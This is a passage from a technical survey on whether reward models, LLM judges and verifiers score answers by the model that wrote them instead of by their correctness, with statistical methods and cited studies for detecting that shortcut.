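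The reward models also seem to treat the source more uniformly than people do. Source models can be ranked by the average score of their chosen responses or of their rejected ones. The two rankings agreed with a tau of 0.69 for the users' ratings and 0.80 for the reward models' scores. A scorer that gave each source model a fixed bonus would produce high agreement, because the bonus would apply to chosen and rejected responses alike. However, random variation in the users' ratings would also lower their tau, so the gap is only suggestive.

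Using a single source model removes the source shortcut, but a reward model can still learn other accidents of data collection. Reward models trained on COMMUNITY, which has only one source, did much worse on held-out pairs from users with no more than secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the team found no difference in their English proficiency or choice of topics. The team concluded that the reward models had memorized a trait of this group through its prompts and preferences, although the models had received no information about the users.

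Verhoeven and colleagues also cite *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) as earlier evidence that reward models' scores depend on which model wrote the answer. *CHARM* calibrates reward models against scores from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models.

### Resemblance to a model's writing

The PRISM analysis uses the recorded source of each response. *One Bias After Another* instead measures how closely a response resembles a given language model's writing, whoever wrote it. This method can test reward models whose training data recorded no sources. The team tested five, including some of the highest-scoring available at the time.

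A language model $m$ gives each successive token $y_t$ of a response a probability, based on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Adding up the logarithms and dividing by the response's length in bytes gives

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_t \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the negative cross-entropy per byte, which is higher for text that $m$ predicts better. Dividing by bytes allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers.

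Predictable text need not be in any particular model's style, since every language model finds a stock phrase likely. The team therefore subtracted the median value for a panel of other language models:

$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

The panel-relative cross-entropy is $s_m$ minus the panel's median. If $s_m$ is $-0.50$ and the median is $-0.60$, the difference is $+0.10$, so the response is more typical of $m$ than of the other models. If both values are $-0.20$, the difference is zero, so the response is very predictable but shows no sign of $m$'s style.

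The team took 2,400 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, from a dataset with responses by 24 language models. It calculated $\Delta s_m$ for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and then its Spearman correlation with the reward. This correlation compares rank orders and runs from $-1$ to $1$. The table gives the average size of the ten correlations, ignoring sign, and three individual ones:

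| Reward model | Average size | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Own base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.07 | not in panel |

The uncertainty on each correlation is about 0.02 or 0.03, so most of them differ reliably from zero. Resemblance to a model can lower the reward as well as raise it. Rewards from the DeBERTa reward model, an older design, had a correlation of $-0.23$ with resemblance to Gemma-2-9B.

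### How large the correlations are

An average correlation of 0.1 is small. Its square, a rough measure of shared variation, is 1%, compared with about 14% for the largest correlation, 0.37. If reward and resemblance to model $m$'s writing followed a joint normal distribution, the response more like $m$'s writing in a random pair would get the higher reward about 53% of the time at a correlation of 0.1 and 62% at 0.37, compared with 50% by chance.

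In the same paper, the correlation between reward and response length on *RewardBench 2*, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, ranged from 0.27 to 0.61 for these five reward models. The typical style correlation is well below that range, but the largest fall within it. The comparison is rough because the responses came from different datasets.

The style correlations also combine responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt. The team calculated the correlation with length both ways, on another set of prompts with 64 responses each. Its average size was 0.32 across all prompts together but only 0.10 within prompts. The style correlations could also be smaller within prompts.

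Quality could explain this result too. A capable language model may give relatively high probability to good responses, so a reward model that gave good responses higher rewards would appear to favour that model's style. The two Qwen2.5 columns fit this explanation, since resemblance to the 7-billion-parameter model goes with higher rewards from all five reward models, while resemblance to the much smaller model goes with slightly lower rewards.

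Other results fit it less well. Gemma-3-12B is larger than either Qwen2.5 model, but its correlations with the five rewards all lie between $-0.09$ and $0.01$. The DeBERTa reward model has 26.4% accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, where chance is 25%, yet its style correlations are as large on average as those of much better reward models. Its strong preference for long responses might explain some of these correlations.

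The correlations remained significant when the team repeated the analysis with other correlation measures, other length adjustments in $s_m$ and other panels of models. None of these checks compared responses of equal quality, so although the correlations show that reward varies with resemblance to particular models, they don't establish how much of the reward is undeserved. In separate tests, the team found that a simple linear correction was less suitable for this sensitivity than for simpler biases such as length.

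### Inherited from the base model or learned from labels

A reward model usually starts as a language model, called its base model, whose features already reflect the kind of text it tends to produce. The reward model might therefore favour its base model's writing even if the preference labels don't. A source shortcut learned from the labels would instead favour whichever models did well in the training data. Balancing the labels across source models would remove the pattern that produces the shortcut, but could leave an inherited preference in place.

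*RewardBench 2* contains responses from 20 language models, so it can show which models' responses a reward model ranks higher. According to *One Bias After Another*, Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. Their analysis used inverse ranks, in which first place counts as 1, second place as one half, and so on. This tendency could come from features inherited from the base model or from training data that contained many successful responses by related models, and the ranks alone aren't enough to tell which.

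The style correlations are weak evidence against inheritance as the main cause, since inheritance should make each reward model favour its own base model most. All five favour Qwen2.5-7B most. Three of them went through the same Skywork training process but started from different base models, none of which was Qwen2.5-7B. The smallest of these three has a slightly negative correlation with its own base model. The other two reward models are built on Llama and DeBERTa.

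Two of the reward models start from Llama-3.1-8B but were trained by different organisations. Averaged over the ten language models, their correlations differ by 0.09. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models share a training process but have different base models, and their correlations differ by about 0.05. For resemblance to Llama-2-7B, the correlations are $0.01$ and $-0.21$ for the two models built on Llama-3.1-8B, and $-0.21$ and $-0.12$ for the two from Skywork.

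These comparisons suggest that training matters at least as much as the base model, though they involve very few reward models. They can't show which part of the training is responsible, because the organisations' data and methods may differ in many ways besides the mix of source models. A direct test would hold the base model and the responses fixed and vary only how often each source model's responses win.

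### When the judge is told who wrote the text

Researchers can separate source from quality more cleanly by keeping the text fixed and changing only a label that says who wrote it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) did this with two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It asked each model to choose the better of two texts, each with a sentence attributing it to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. It then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the model chose the first text under one arrangement than under the other.

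One study used 100 pairs of answers to questions on Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people, so the label "language model" was always false. The judges generally favoured texts labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's, and both over texts of unknown origin. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when it was labelled as human and the second as a language model's, but 61% of the time when the labels were reversed. For GPT-4o, the same swap lowered the rate from 78% to 62%.

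The effects on the Reddit answers were mostly smaller. The human and language-model labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 4 percentage points and Gemini's by 6. Labeling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source had a larger effect on GPT-4o, which chose the first answer 62% of the time when it had the expert label and 44% when the labels were reversed. The team reports no error bars. A shift of 4 points is a net change of four decisions in 100, which could easily be chance, but the shifts of 16 to 22 points are harder to dismiss as chance.

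The judges also gave a short reason for each decision. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the label. Generative verifiers write out a check before giving a verdict. If they behaved the same way, the written check would look like an assessment of the answer even when the source had influenced the verdict.

Because the text stays the same, the experiment shows that the stated source caused the change. However, it doesn't test whether a judge can recognise the source from the writing and use it. The judges were general-purpose models following a prompt, so any bias came from their general training rather than from training on a pool of graded answers in which some models did better than others.

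A judge may mark down a text labelled as a language model's and still favour its own writing when the only clues to the source are in the text. Marioriyad and colleagues contrast their result with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which language models judged unlabelled texts and preferred their own. Tests with explicit labels therefore can't replace tests of the source shortcut.

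### Verifiers trained on correctness

There is much less evidence about verifiers. The reward models in these experiments learned from preferences, and the judges in *The Silent Judge* received no training for the task. None of the experiments trained a verifier on correct and incorrect answers from several source models and then measured how much its scores depended on the source.

*One Bias After Another* tests correctness with the source held fixed, as part of its work on length. The team had one Llama model solve each grade-school mathematics problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. Four of the five reward models gave the correct solution the higher score between 75% and 85% of the time. DeBERTa did so 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Since the same model wrote both solutions, recognising the source couldn't help, so the four better reward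 models evidently have some ability to judge answers, despite their sensitivity to style. The test doesn't show whether they would rely on the source if the two solutions came from different models.

*Variation in Verification* finds that verifiers miss more errors by stronger models, which is more directly relevant to whether they score the source model. A verifier would show this pattern if it gave higher scores to answers from models that are usually right. It would also show it if it scored only the answer and stronger models' errors were harder to detect, as the study suggests.

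How much the source model affects a reward model's scores is a poor guide to how much it affects a verifier's. People may like the way a particular model writes, in which case a reward model is partly right to favour its style. A verifier should not favour it at all, because style doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

The training objectives differ too, in a way that could make verifiers more vulnerable. Suppose a scorer's output is the sum of an assessment of the answer, $a(x,y)$, and a bonus $b_m$ for its source model $m$. In a preference pair written by one model, the bonus cancels:

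$$[\,a(x,y_c) + b_m\,] - [\,a(x,y_r) + b_m\,] = a(x,y_c) - a(x,y_r)$$

When both answers in a pair come from the same source model, the bonus cancels, so the pair does not train a reward model to learn it. About a third of the pairs in PRISM are like this. A verifier scores each answer separately, with $p = \sigma(a(x,y) + b_m)$, so the bonus never cancels and every graded answer affects it, even when each problem has answers from only one model. If a source model is right more often than the verifier's assessment $a$ predicts, raising $b_m$ lowers the loss.

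## Detecting the shortcut within one dataset

To look for the source shortcut in a verifier, a developer needs graded answers, the verifier's score for each one, and a record of which model wrote it. The verifier shouldn't have seen the problems in training, since memorized answers can hide the shortcut. The easiest tests need only this data. Others also need the verifier's features, and the most laborious need new text.

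### What the source's name predicts

The first test does not use the verifier. The developer measures each source model's accuracy on half of the problems, uses that accuracy as the score for all of the model's answers to the other half, and computes the AUROC. In the earlier pool, where model A is right 80% of the time and model B 20%, this source-only baseline reaches 0.80. A verifier that also reaches 0.80 on that pool may have learned only to score answers by their source model.

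A baseline near 0.5 means that a verifier could gain little from identifying the source model, provided the baseline is also near 0.5 within each subject. A high baseline shows that the verifier could have used the shortcut, but doesn't show whether it did.

Scoring each answer by the accuracy of the same model's other answers avoids the split but makes the baseline too low. Leaving out a correct answer lowers the average of the rest, so a correct answer from A would score 399/499 and an incorrect one 400/499. This reverses every comparison between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the baseline for the pool drops from 0.80 to 0.64. Bulut (2026) explains the problem with baselines of this kind in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*.

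A baseline can also use the text but ignore its meaning. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) applied one to hallucination detectors, most of which use a language model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is false. Four of the paper's six datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. The baseline measures only how much the wording of the two answers overlaps, giving rarer words more weight. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four, and 0.89, 0.71 and 0.69 on the others. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the language model wrote its own responses to the same material.

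Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector's result as suspect if it comes within 0.05 of the baseline. This rule can flag a possible shortcut but can't confirm one, because two scorers can have the same AUROC for different reasons. For example, the earlier verifier that combined the source with a weak content check has some ability to judge answers, but the rule would flag it because its pooled AUROC of 0.83 is only 0.03 above the source-only baseline. *PARALLAX* describes the baseline as performing at chance on the two datasets of freely generated responses, but reports 0.77 for one of them, HaluBench. DRIFT still had a clear lead there, with 0.91.

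The word-overlap baseline needs a reference answer, which a verifier doesn't have when it is in use. A closer equivalent for verifiers would be a simple classifier that is given only how often each word appears in an answer, without the problem. It can detect a model's vocabulary but not whether the reasoning holds together.

### Splitting the pooled AUROC

Some of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC come from a single source model and the rest from two different ones, so the average splits exactly into two parts:

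$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_m C_m I_m}{\left(\sum_m C_m\right)\left(\sum_m I_m\right)}$$

Here $C_m$ and $I_m$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers from model $m$, and $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both answers have the same source. In the two-source pool, 80,000 of the 250,000 pairs are same-source, so $\lambda = 0.32$. The verifier that uses only the source has a within-source AUROC of 0.50. It ranks the correct answer higher in 160,000 of the 170,000 pairs with different sources, which gives a between-source AUROC of about 0.94. Its AUROC over the whole pool is $0.32 \times 0.50 + 0.68 \times 0.94$, or about 0.80.

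The pooled AUROC alone only loosely constrains the within-source AUROC. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, derive the range of within-source values possible for a given pooled AUROC when the AUROC splits into two parts. By their formula, a pooled AUROC of 0.80 in this pool is compatible with any within-source AUROC from 0.375 to 1.

They also show that a pooled figure can be too pessimistic. One scorer checked only whether a solution to a mathematics problem put its answer in the required format. After the language model's training, the scorer's AUROC against overall success fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to chance, although it still ranked successes above format failures 99.5% of the time. The AUROC fell because the language model had learned the format, so 96% of the remaining failures were in the mathematics, which the scorer was not meant to check.

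The between-source part splits further into pairs where choosing by source gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. The table compares the three verifiers already described for the two-source pool.

| AUROC | Source only | Content only | Source and weak content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Within source | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A correct, B incorrect | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
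| B correct, A incorrect | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The last row is the most informative. A figure well below 0.5 there means the verifier usually scores A's wrong answers above B's right ones. If the verifier only missed A's mistakes, it should score them about as highly as correct answers, which would put the figure near 0.5. A gap between the within-source and between-source figures is weaker evidence of the shortcut, since a weak model's mistakes may be easier to spot and that can also produce a gap.

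The split requires source models that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In preference data where the larger model's answer is always preferred, $\lambda$ is zero and no within-source AUROC exists. The within-source average gives the most weight to the source models with the most pairs, so each model's AUROC is worth checking separately.

### Fixing the prompt as well as the source

Two answers from the same model usually respond to different prompts, and some prompts are much harder than others. A verifier can therefore get a high within-source AUROC by detecting which prompts are hard, without assessing whether any answer is correct.

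*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single model attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90, although it can't tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

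The same study examined predictors of whether a software agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, will fail. One of its datasets has 6,834 attempts by 17 models at 134 tasks. These are the AUROCs for predicting failure:

| What the predictor uses | Pooled | Same model and same task |
|---|---|---|
| The task's difficulty rating and subject area | 0.826 | 0.5 |
| The name of the model | 0.568 | 0.5 |
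| Both | 0.845 | 0.5 |
| The opening steps of the attempt | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |

In the pooled comparison, the predictors that read part of the attempt did worse than a predictor that had no access to it. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, the predictors that read part of the attempt performed close to chance. The model's name contributed little in this dataset, so a developer who ran only the source-only baseline would have found almost no cause for concern.

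Bulut found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Earlier work had reported that a linear probe on a model's features could predict, after four tokens, whether its solution would be correct. Bulut rebuilt the experiment with 128 problems and many attempts at each by one 7-billion-parameter model. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its AUROC within each problem averaged 0.496, close to chance, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. Since one model wrote every solution, differences between source models can't explain the pooled result, and the probe had mostly learned which problems were hard.

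*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) shows why the pooled figure hides this. It tested measures of how certain a language model is of its own tokens, using one model and one dataset at a time. For one measure, the AUROC was 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. About 99% of the pairs were from different questions, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799.

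The remedy is to compare answers that share both source and prompt. This requires several answers from each model to each problem, and only problems where a model gave both right and wrong answers count. The 6,834 agent attempts yielded 1,000 usable pairs. Even a respectable average on such pairs may come mainly from weak models' obvious failures. Across the 17 models, the AUROC for the same model and task was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

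Results can also be well above chance. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) computed a reward model's AUROC separately in each group that had both correct and incorrect responses. The median was 0.92, but the mean was 0.79 because the reward model did very badly in a few groups.

If the dataset has only one answer per model and problem, no two answers share both. The developer can then build a baseline predictor from the source model and the prompt, add the verifier's score, and see whether prediction improves on new problems. Bulut ran this test on signals from the early part of a solution. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the result is consistent with either no benefit or a moderate one.

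Another comparison fixes the prompt and varies the source. The developer takes the problems that A got wrong and B got right, and counts how often the verifier prefers B's answer. A verifier that scores only the source never prefers it. Difficulty can't explain this, because both answers are to the same problem. Such problems may be scarce. If A and B make independent errors, there are about 40 in every 1,000.

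Developers can hold other suspected cues fixed in the same way. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tested confidence scores for models that take images and sound as well as text. The scores partly reflected how many of a model's sampled answers agreed. Among questions with equal agreement, one score's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

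### Accuracy in each group

Calculating group accuracy requires only the same records and a cut-off. The sign of a source shortcut is low accuracy on both A's incorrect answers and B's correct ones. Low accuracy on just one of these groups is weaker evidence, because a cut-off that is too low can reduce accuracy on incorrect answers from both models.

Group accuracy and within-source AUROC can lead to different conclusions about the same verifier. The verifier that combines source with a weak content check has a within-source AUROC of 0.60, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it accepts every answer from A and rejects every answer from B, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. With a separate cut-off for each source model, its accuracy would be 60% in all four groups.

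The groups that matter most are usually the smallest, so their accuracy estimates are imprecise. With 100 answers and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A few grading mistakes can also distort the result, for instance if some of B's answers were marked correct because they reached the right number, but the verifier rightly rejected them for faulty reasoning. Problem difficulty also affects the result, since A's incorrect answers probably come from harder problems than its correct ones.

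### Probing the features

With access to the features $h$, a developer can examine how the source model affects the final layer's output. They train a linear probe to predict the source model and test it on answers to new problems. The probe will probably succeed, as the READER probes did.

A decodable source need not be a used source, so the developer also has to compare the probe with the scoring layer. One measure is the cosine of the angle between the scoring weights $w$ and the probe's weights $v$:

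$$\cos(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A value near zero means the two sets of weights point in unrelated directions, and a value near 1 or −1 means they rely on much the same features. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) tested this idea on fetal ultrasound images, after discarding directions in which the features barely vary. In a network that had learned to recognise the body part in each image, a probe could identify which scanner had produced the image with an AUROC of 0.914. Yet the two sets of weights were nearly perpendicular. The team then removed images so that most pictures of each body part came from one scanner, and trained new networks. The two sets of weights became more closely aligned, especially in networks that had also learned to identify the scanner.

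The cosine doesn't show whether the network uses the scanner to recognise the body part or the reverse. It also means nothing if the probe is poor. In a second network, which predicted premature birth, the weights of the birth-weight probe aligned strongly with those for the prediction, but the probe had an AUROC of only 0.612. A cosine of zero doesn't guarantee independence either, because perpendicular weights can still give correlated outputs when the features are correlated.

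A more direct measure compares average scores between source models among answers with the same label $c$:

$$\bar{s}_{A,c} - \bar{s}_{B,c} = w \cdot \big(\bar{h}_{A,c} - \bar{h}_{B,c}\big)$$

The left side can be computed without the features, and the right side shows which features produce the gap. In the two-feature verifier, the source feature differs by 2 between the models and has a weight of 1.39, so A's answers score 2.78 higher than B's whether they are correct or not. The content check contributes nothing because it is equally reliable for both models. In real data, some of the gap may come from differences in prompt difficulty or reasoning quality, so the comparison is cleaner on problems both models answered.

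A low within-source AUROC also doesn't prove that the features lack information about correctness, because the final layer may rely on an easier cue instead. Bulut checked for this by subtracting each problem's average features and training a new probe on what remained. After 32 tokens, the probe reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556, a small but detectable signal. A separate analysis traced most of the signal to three of the 22 problems. Bulut ran both checks after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory. A developer could subtract each source model's average features and train a probe in the same way, to test whether the features contain information about correctness that a new final layer could use.

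### Changing the style and keeping the answer

All of these tests look for patterns in existing answers, but showing that a model's style changes the score requires changing the style. A developer can take an answer from B, have a language model rewrite it in A's style, check that the reasoning and the result are unchanged, and score both versions. The two scores should be nearly the same if the verifier scores content, but if its score depends only on the source, it should move from 0.2 to 0.8 when the imitation works.

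The size of the score change is easier to interpret when compared with the change from a second edit that keeps the style but introduces an error, like the one-word change in the Schrödinger's cat example from *RM-Bench*. If changing the style moves the score much more than introducing a real mistake does, the scorer gives style too much weight relative to correctness.

Rewriting tends to change more than the developer asked for. *RATE* (2024) illustrates this with a text that began with a vowel and contained typing errors. A reward model gave it −7.6. A language model rewrote it so it no longer began with a vowel, and the reward rose to −5.6, but the rewrite had also corrected the typing errors. When the language model rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had made no difference. *RATE* therefore compares the rewrite with the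 rewrite of the rewrite, because both contain the same incidental corrections. To apply this to source models, a developer would rewrite A's answer in B's style, rewrite the result back in A's style, and compare those two versions.

This doubles the number of rewrites but is still affordable. *RATE* reports spending about \$60 to produce both sets for 25,000 texts. Checking that each rewritten mathematical solution still makes the same argument would probably cost more.

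The rewrite may also fail to change the apparent source, since Sun and colleagues could usually still recognise a model from rephrased text. A developer should therefore run the rewritten answers through a source classifier. If the classifier still attributes them to B, an unchanged score doesn't show that the verifier ignores the source.

A model leaves traces other than style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tried to stop language models from favouring their own answers when judging. The team had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often, and their harmful self-preference increased. The team suggests that a judge can recognise an answer by the opinion it expresses as well as by its style. These judges were general-purpose models following a prompt,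 but a trained verifier could likewise recognise A by its choice of method, which would remain after a rewrite that preserves the reasoning.

Changing only the stated author is much simpler. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that author labels shift judges' scores even when the text is identical, in line with the label-swapping experiments of Marioriyad and colleagues. But a verifier normally sees only the problem and the answer, so there is no label to swap.

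A developer can also keep the answer the same and change the scorer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how language models ranked their own answers to medical questions with how a panel of other models ranked the same answers. Qwen ranked its own answers higher than the panel did, even though they came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The quality of the answers can't explain that difference, because Qwen and the panel ranked the same text. A developer could check in the same way whether a verifier rates A's answers higher than other verifiers do. The other verifiers would need different training data, since verifiers trained on the same pool could share the preference for A and hide it.

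## Detecting the shortcut by comparing datasets

Tests within one dataset depend on counterexamples, such as correct answers from a model that is usually wrong. Some training sets have none, and others have too few for a reliable measurement. In either case, a developer can test the verifier on a second dataset where the link between source model and correctness is different. A verifier that has learned "model A's answers are usually right" will do worse there, while one that has learned to find errors should do about as well as before.

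The second dataset can reverse the models' order of accuracy, contain answers from only one model, or contain answers from a model that was missing from the training data.

### Reversing the order of accuracy

In the earlier two-source pool, model A is right 80% of the time and model B 20%. To reverse this, the developer collects a fresh pool of the same size, using problems the verifier hasn't seen. They keep all 100 of A's incorrect answers and a random 25 of its 400 correct ones. From B, they keep all 100 correct answers and a random 25 of the 400 incorrect ones. In the resulting 250 answers, A is right 20% of the time and B 80%.

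The verifier that uses only the source still accepts every answer from A and rejects every answer from B. It is now right about 25 answers from each model, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 20% and its pooled AUROC from 0.80 to 0.20. The verifier that judges only content keeps its AUROC of 0.75.

Partial reversals have smaller effects. If both models contribute the same number of answers, and A is right with frequency $a$ and B with frequency $b$, the accuracy of the source-only verifier is

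$$\text{Acc} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}$$

This gives an accuracy of 80% for the original pool, 50% when the models are equally accurate, and 20% after full reversal. A developer with several datasets can check whether a verifier's accuracy follows this line.

An AUROC well below 0.5 is the most distinctive sign of the shortcut. Random grading errors and mistakes that the verifier can't detect both pull the AUROC toward 0.5. It falls far below 0.5 only if the verifier systematically scores wrong answers above correct ones, which a bias toward A would make it do here.

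Resampling adds nothing to the group accuracies and the AUROC split from one dataset. The developer picks at random within each group, so each group's score distribution stays the same, and the reversed set only gives more weight to the groups where the verifier does badly. New evidence comes from a natural reversal, such as a subject in which B is stronger or a new version of B that overtakes A. For a scorer trained on pairs that always favour the larger model, the developer can use problems that the smaller model solved and the larger one didn't.

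Comparing datasets can also miss the shortcut when the source models' accuracy ranking reverses naturally between subjects. If the training data covered both subjects, the verifier may have learned that A is better at mathematics and B at code, and that rule still works when the test set switches subjects. The ranking therefore has to reverse within a subject.

### Taking every answer from one model

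When all the answers come from one model, a verifier can't use the source to rank them. The pooled AUROC then equals the within-source AUROC, so the source-only verifier drops from 0.80 to 0.50, which is chance. RM-Bench uses this design for mathematics and code.

Accuracy does not reveal the shortcut. The source-only verifier accepts every answer from A and rejects every answer from B, and it is right 80% of the time whether it is tested on A's answers, B's answers or the mixed pool. The developer has to look at how it ranks the answers instead.

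A low AUROC on one model's answers shows that the verifier is poor at judging them, but not that it relies on which model wrote them. A verifier that scored answers at random would also get 0.50.

The developer can also train a verifier on answers from a single source. That verifier can't have learned a source shortcut, so it provides a baseline for one trained on pooled answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues made this comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) with an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained one verifier on eight models' graded answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and separate verifiers on one model's answers each. They tested on one model's answers at a time. On answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pooled verifier had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for the verifier trained only on that model's answers. On answers from a 27-billion-parameter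 Gemma model, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811.

If pooling had taught the verifier to recognise sources instead of judging answers, it should have done worse on these tests. However, the pooled verifier had as much training data as all eight separate verifiers together, which may have offset some of the harm from pooling. The tests also compared answers to different questions, so the verifier may have ranked answers partly by recognising hard questions. Xiao and colleagues found that models tend to struggle with similar questions and that this helps their verifiers transfer between models. The result shows that pooling doesn't have to damage ranking within a source, but the pooled verifier may still have used the source when comparing answers from different models.

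Verhoeven and colleagues used two preference datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. These allow only a rougher comparison, because they also differ in their users and COMMUNITY has more than twice as many pairs.

### Leaving one model out

In a leave-one-source-out test, the developer trains a verifier on answers from every source model except one, tests it on the excluded model's answers, and repeats this for each model. The training data doesn't show how accurate the excluded model is, but the verifier may still score that model's answers like those of a similar model.

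Suppose model C is right half the time, and a source-only verifier trained on A and B classifies 90% of C's answers as A's and the rest as B's. C's answers then get an average score of $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, which overstates C's accuracy by 0.24. If the developer adds C to the training data, the verifier can learn C's accuracy, and the average falls to 0.50. The AUROC on C's answers stays near 0.5 in both cases if their resemblance to A's is unrelated to correctness. The developer should therefore check both the AUROC and the gap between the average score and the model's actual accuracy.

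A verifier that judges content could also score C too highly, because C may make mistakes that A and B never made. A verifier that uses the shortcut should err in a more specific way, scoring models missing from the training pool too high if they resemble a strong training model and too low if they resemble a weak one. A source classifier trained on the same pool can show which training model each missing model resembles.

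Leaving a single model out of the training data may be too lenient a test. Ko and colleagues could usually recognise a model family from its later versions, so a verifier trained on one Qwen model may use that model's track record to score the next. Leaving out the whole family avoids this. An equal number of randomly chosen examples should also be removed from the comparison verifier's training data, so that a smaller training set doesn't explain the difference.

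Xiao and colleagues tested their pooled verifier on Qwen3-32B, which wasn't in the training data. Its expected calibration error (the average gap between the predicted probability of a correct answer and the share that are correct) was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence in its answers. The verifier's average score was therefore within about 3 percentage points of the model's true accuracy. But the training pool contained a smaller Qwen3 model, and the prompt named the model that wrote each answer. Good calibration is also weak evidence that the verifier can rank correct answers above incorrect ones, since a verifier that gave every answer the model's average accuracy would have no calibration error.

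*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learned sets of executable checks from GPT-4.1's outputs alone and applied them to outputs from another model. It reports gains of up to 54.4 points in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but in some settings F1 did not improve or dropped slightly. Because the training outputs all came from one model, the checks could not have learned which models were usually right. The test instead shows whether the checks had become too specific to GPT-4.1's outputs, and often they had not.

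### Reading a train-by-test table

A fuller comparison trains a verifier on each dataset and tests every verifier on every dataset. These are the pooled AUROCs for the verifier with one source feature and one weak content feature:

| Training data | Test set where A is stronger | Test set where B is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| B stronger | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| A and B equally accurate | 0.60 | 0.60 |

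Comparisons within a column are the safest, because every verifier in a column scores the same answers. Comparisons within a row combine the effect of the training data with any difference in difficulty between the test sets. If the second test set were just harder, all three verifiers would do worse on it. If the first two verifiers have learned the shortcut, each does better on the test set that matches its training data, while the third, which was trained on equally accurate models, does about equally well on both.

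*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains a real table of this kind. The study examined judges, language models that read two responses to a question, write out their reasoning and pick the better response. The training questions were olympiad-style mathematics problems. The researchers divided the models that answered them into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained some judges on the weak group's responses and others on the strong group's.

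The table shows results for one 24-billion-parameter judge, trained with DPO and tested on new questions. A judge gets credit only if it picks the correct response in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Weak models' responses | Strong models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on weak models' responses | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Trained on strong models' responses | 66.3% | 69.7% |

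The judge trained on weak models' responses loses 3.2 points when it judges strong models' responses instead. Singh and colleagues found a loss in all nine combinations of judge and training method, ranging from 0.9 to 6.2 points, and concluded that such judges perform worse as source models improve. But the three judges without fine-tuning also lost between 2.7 and 4.7 points. The average loss was 3.6 points with fine-tuning and 3.5 without, which suggests that the losses occur because strong models' responses are harder to judge. This comparison is rough, because the judges without fine-tuning started closer to chance and could lose fewer points before reaching it.

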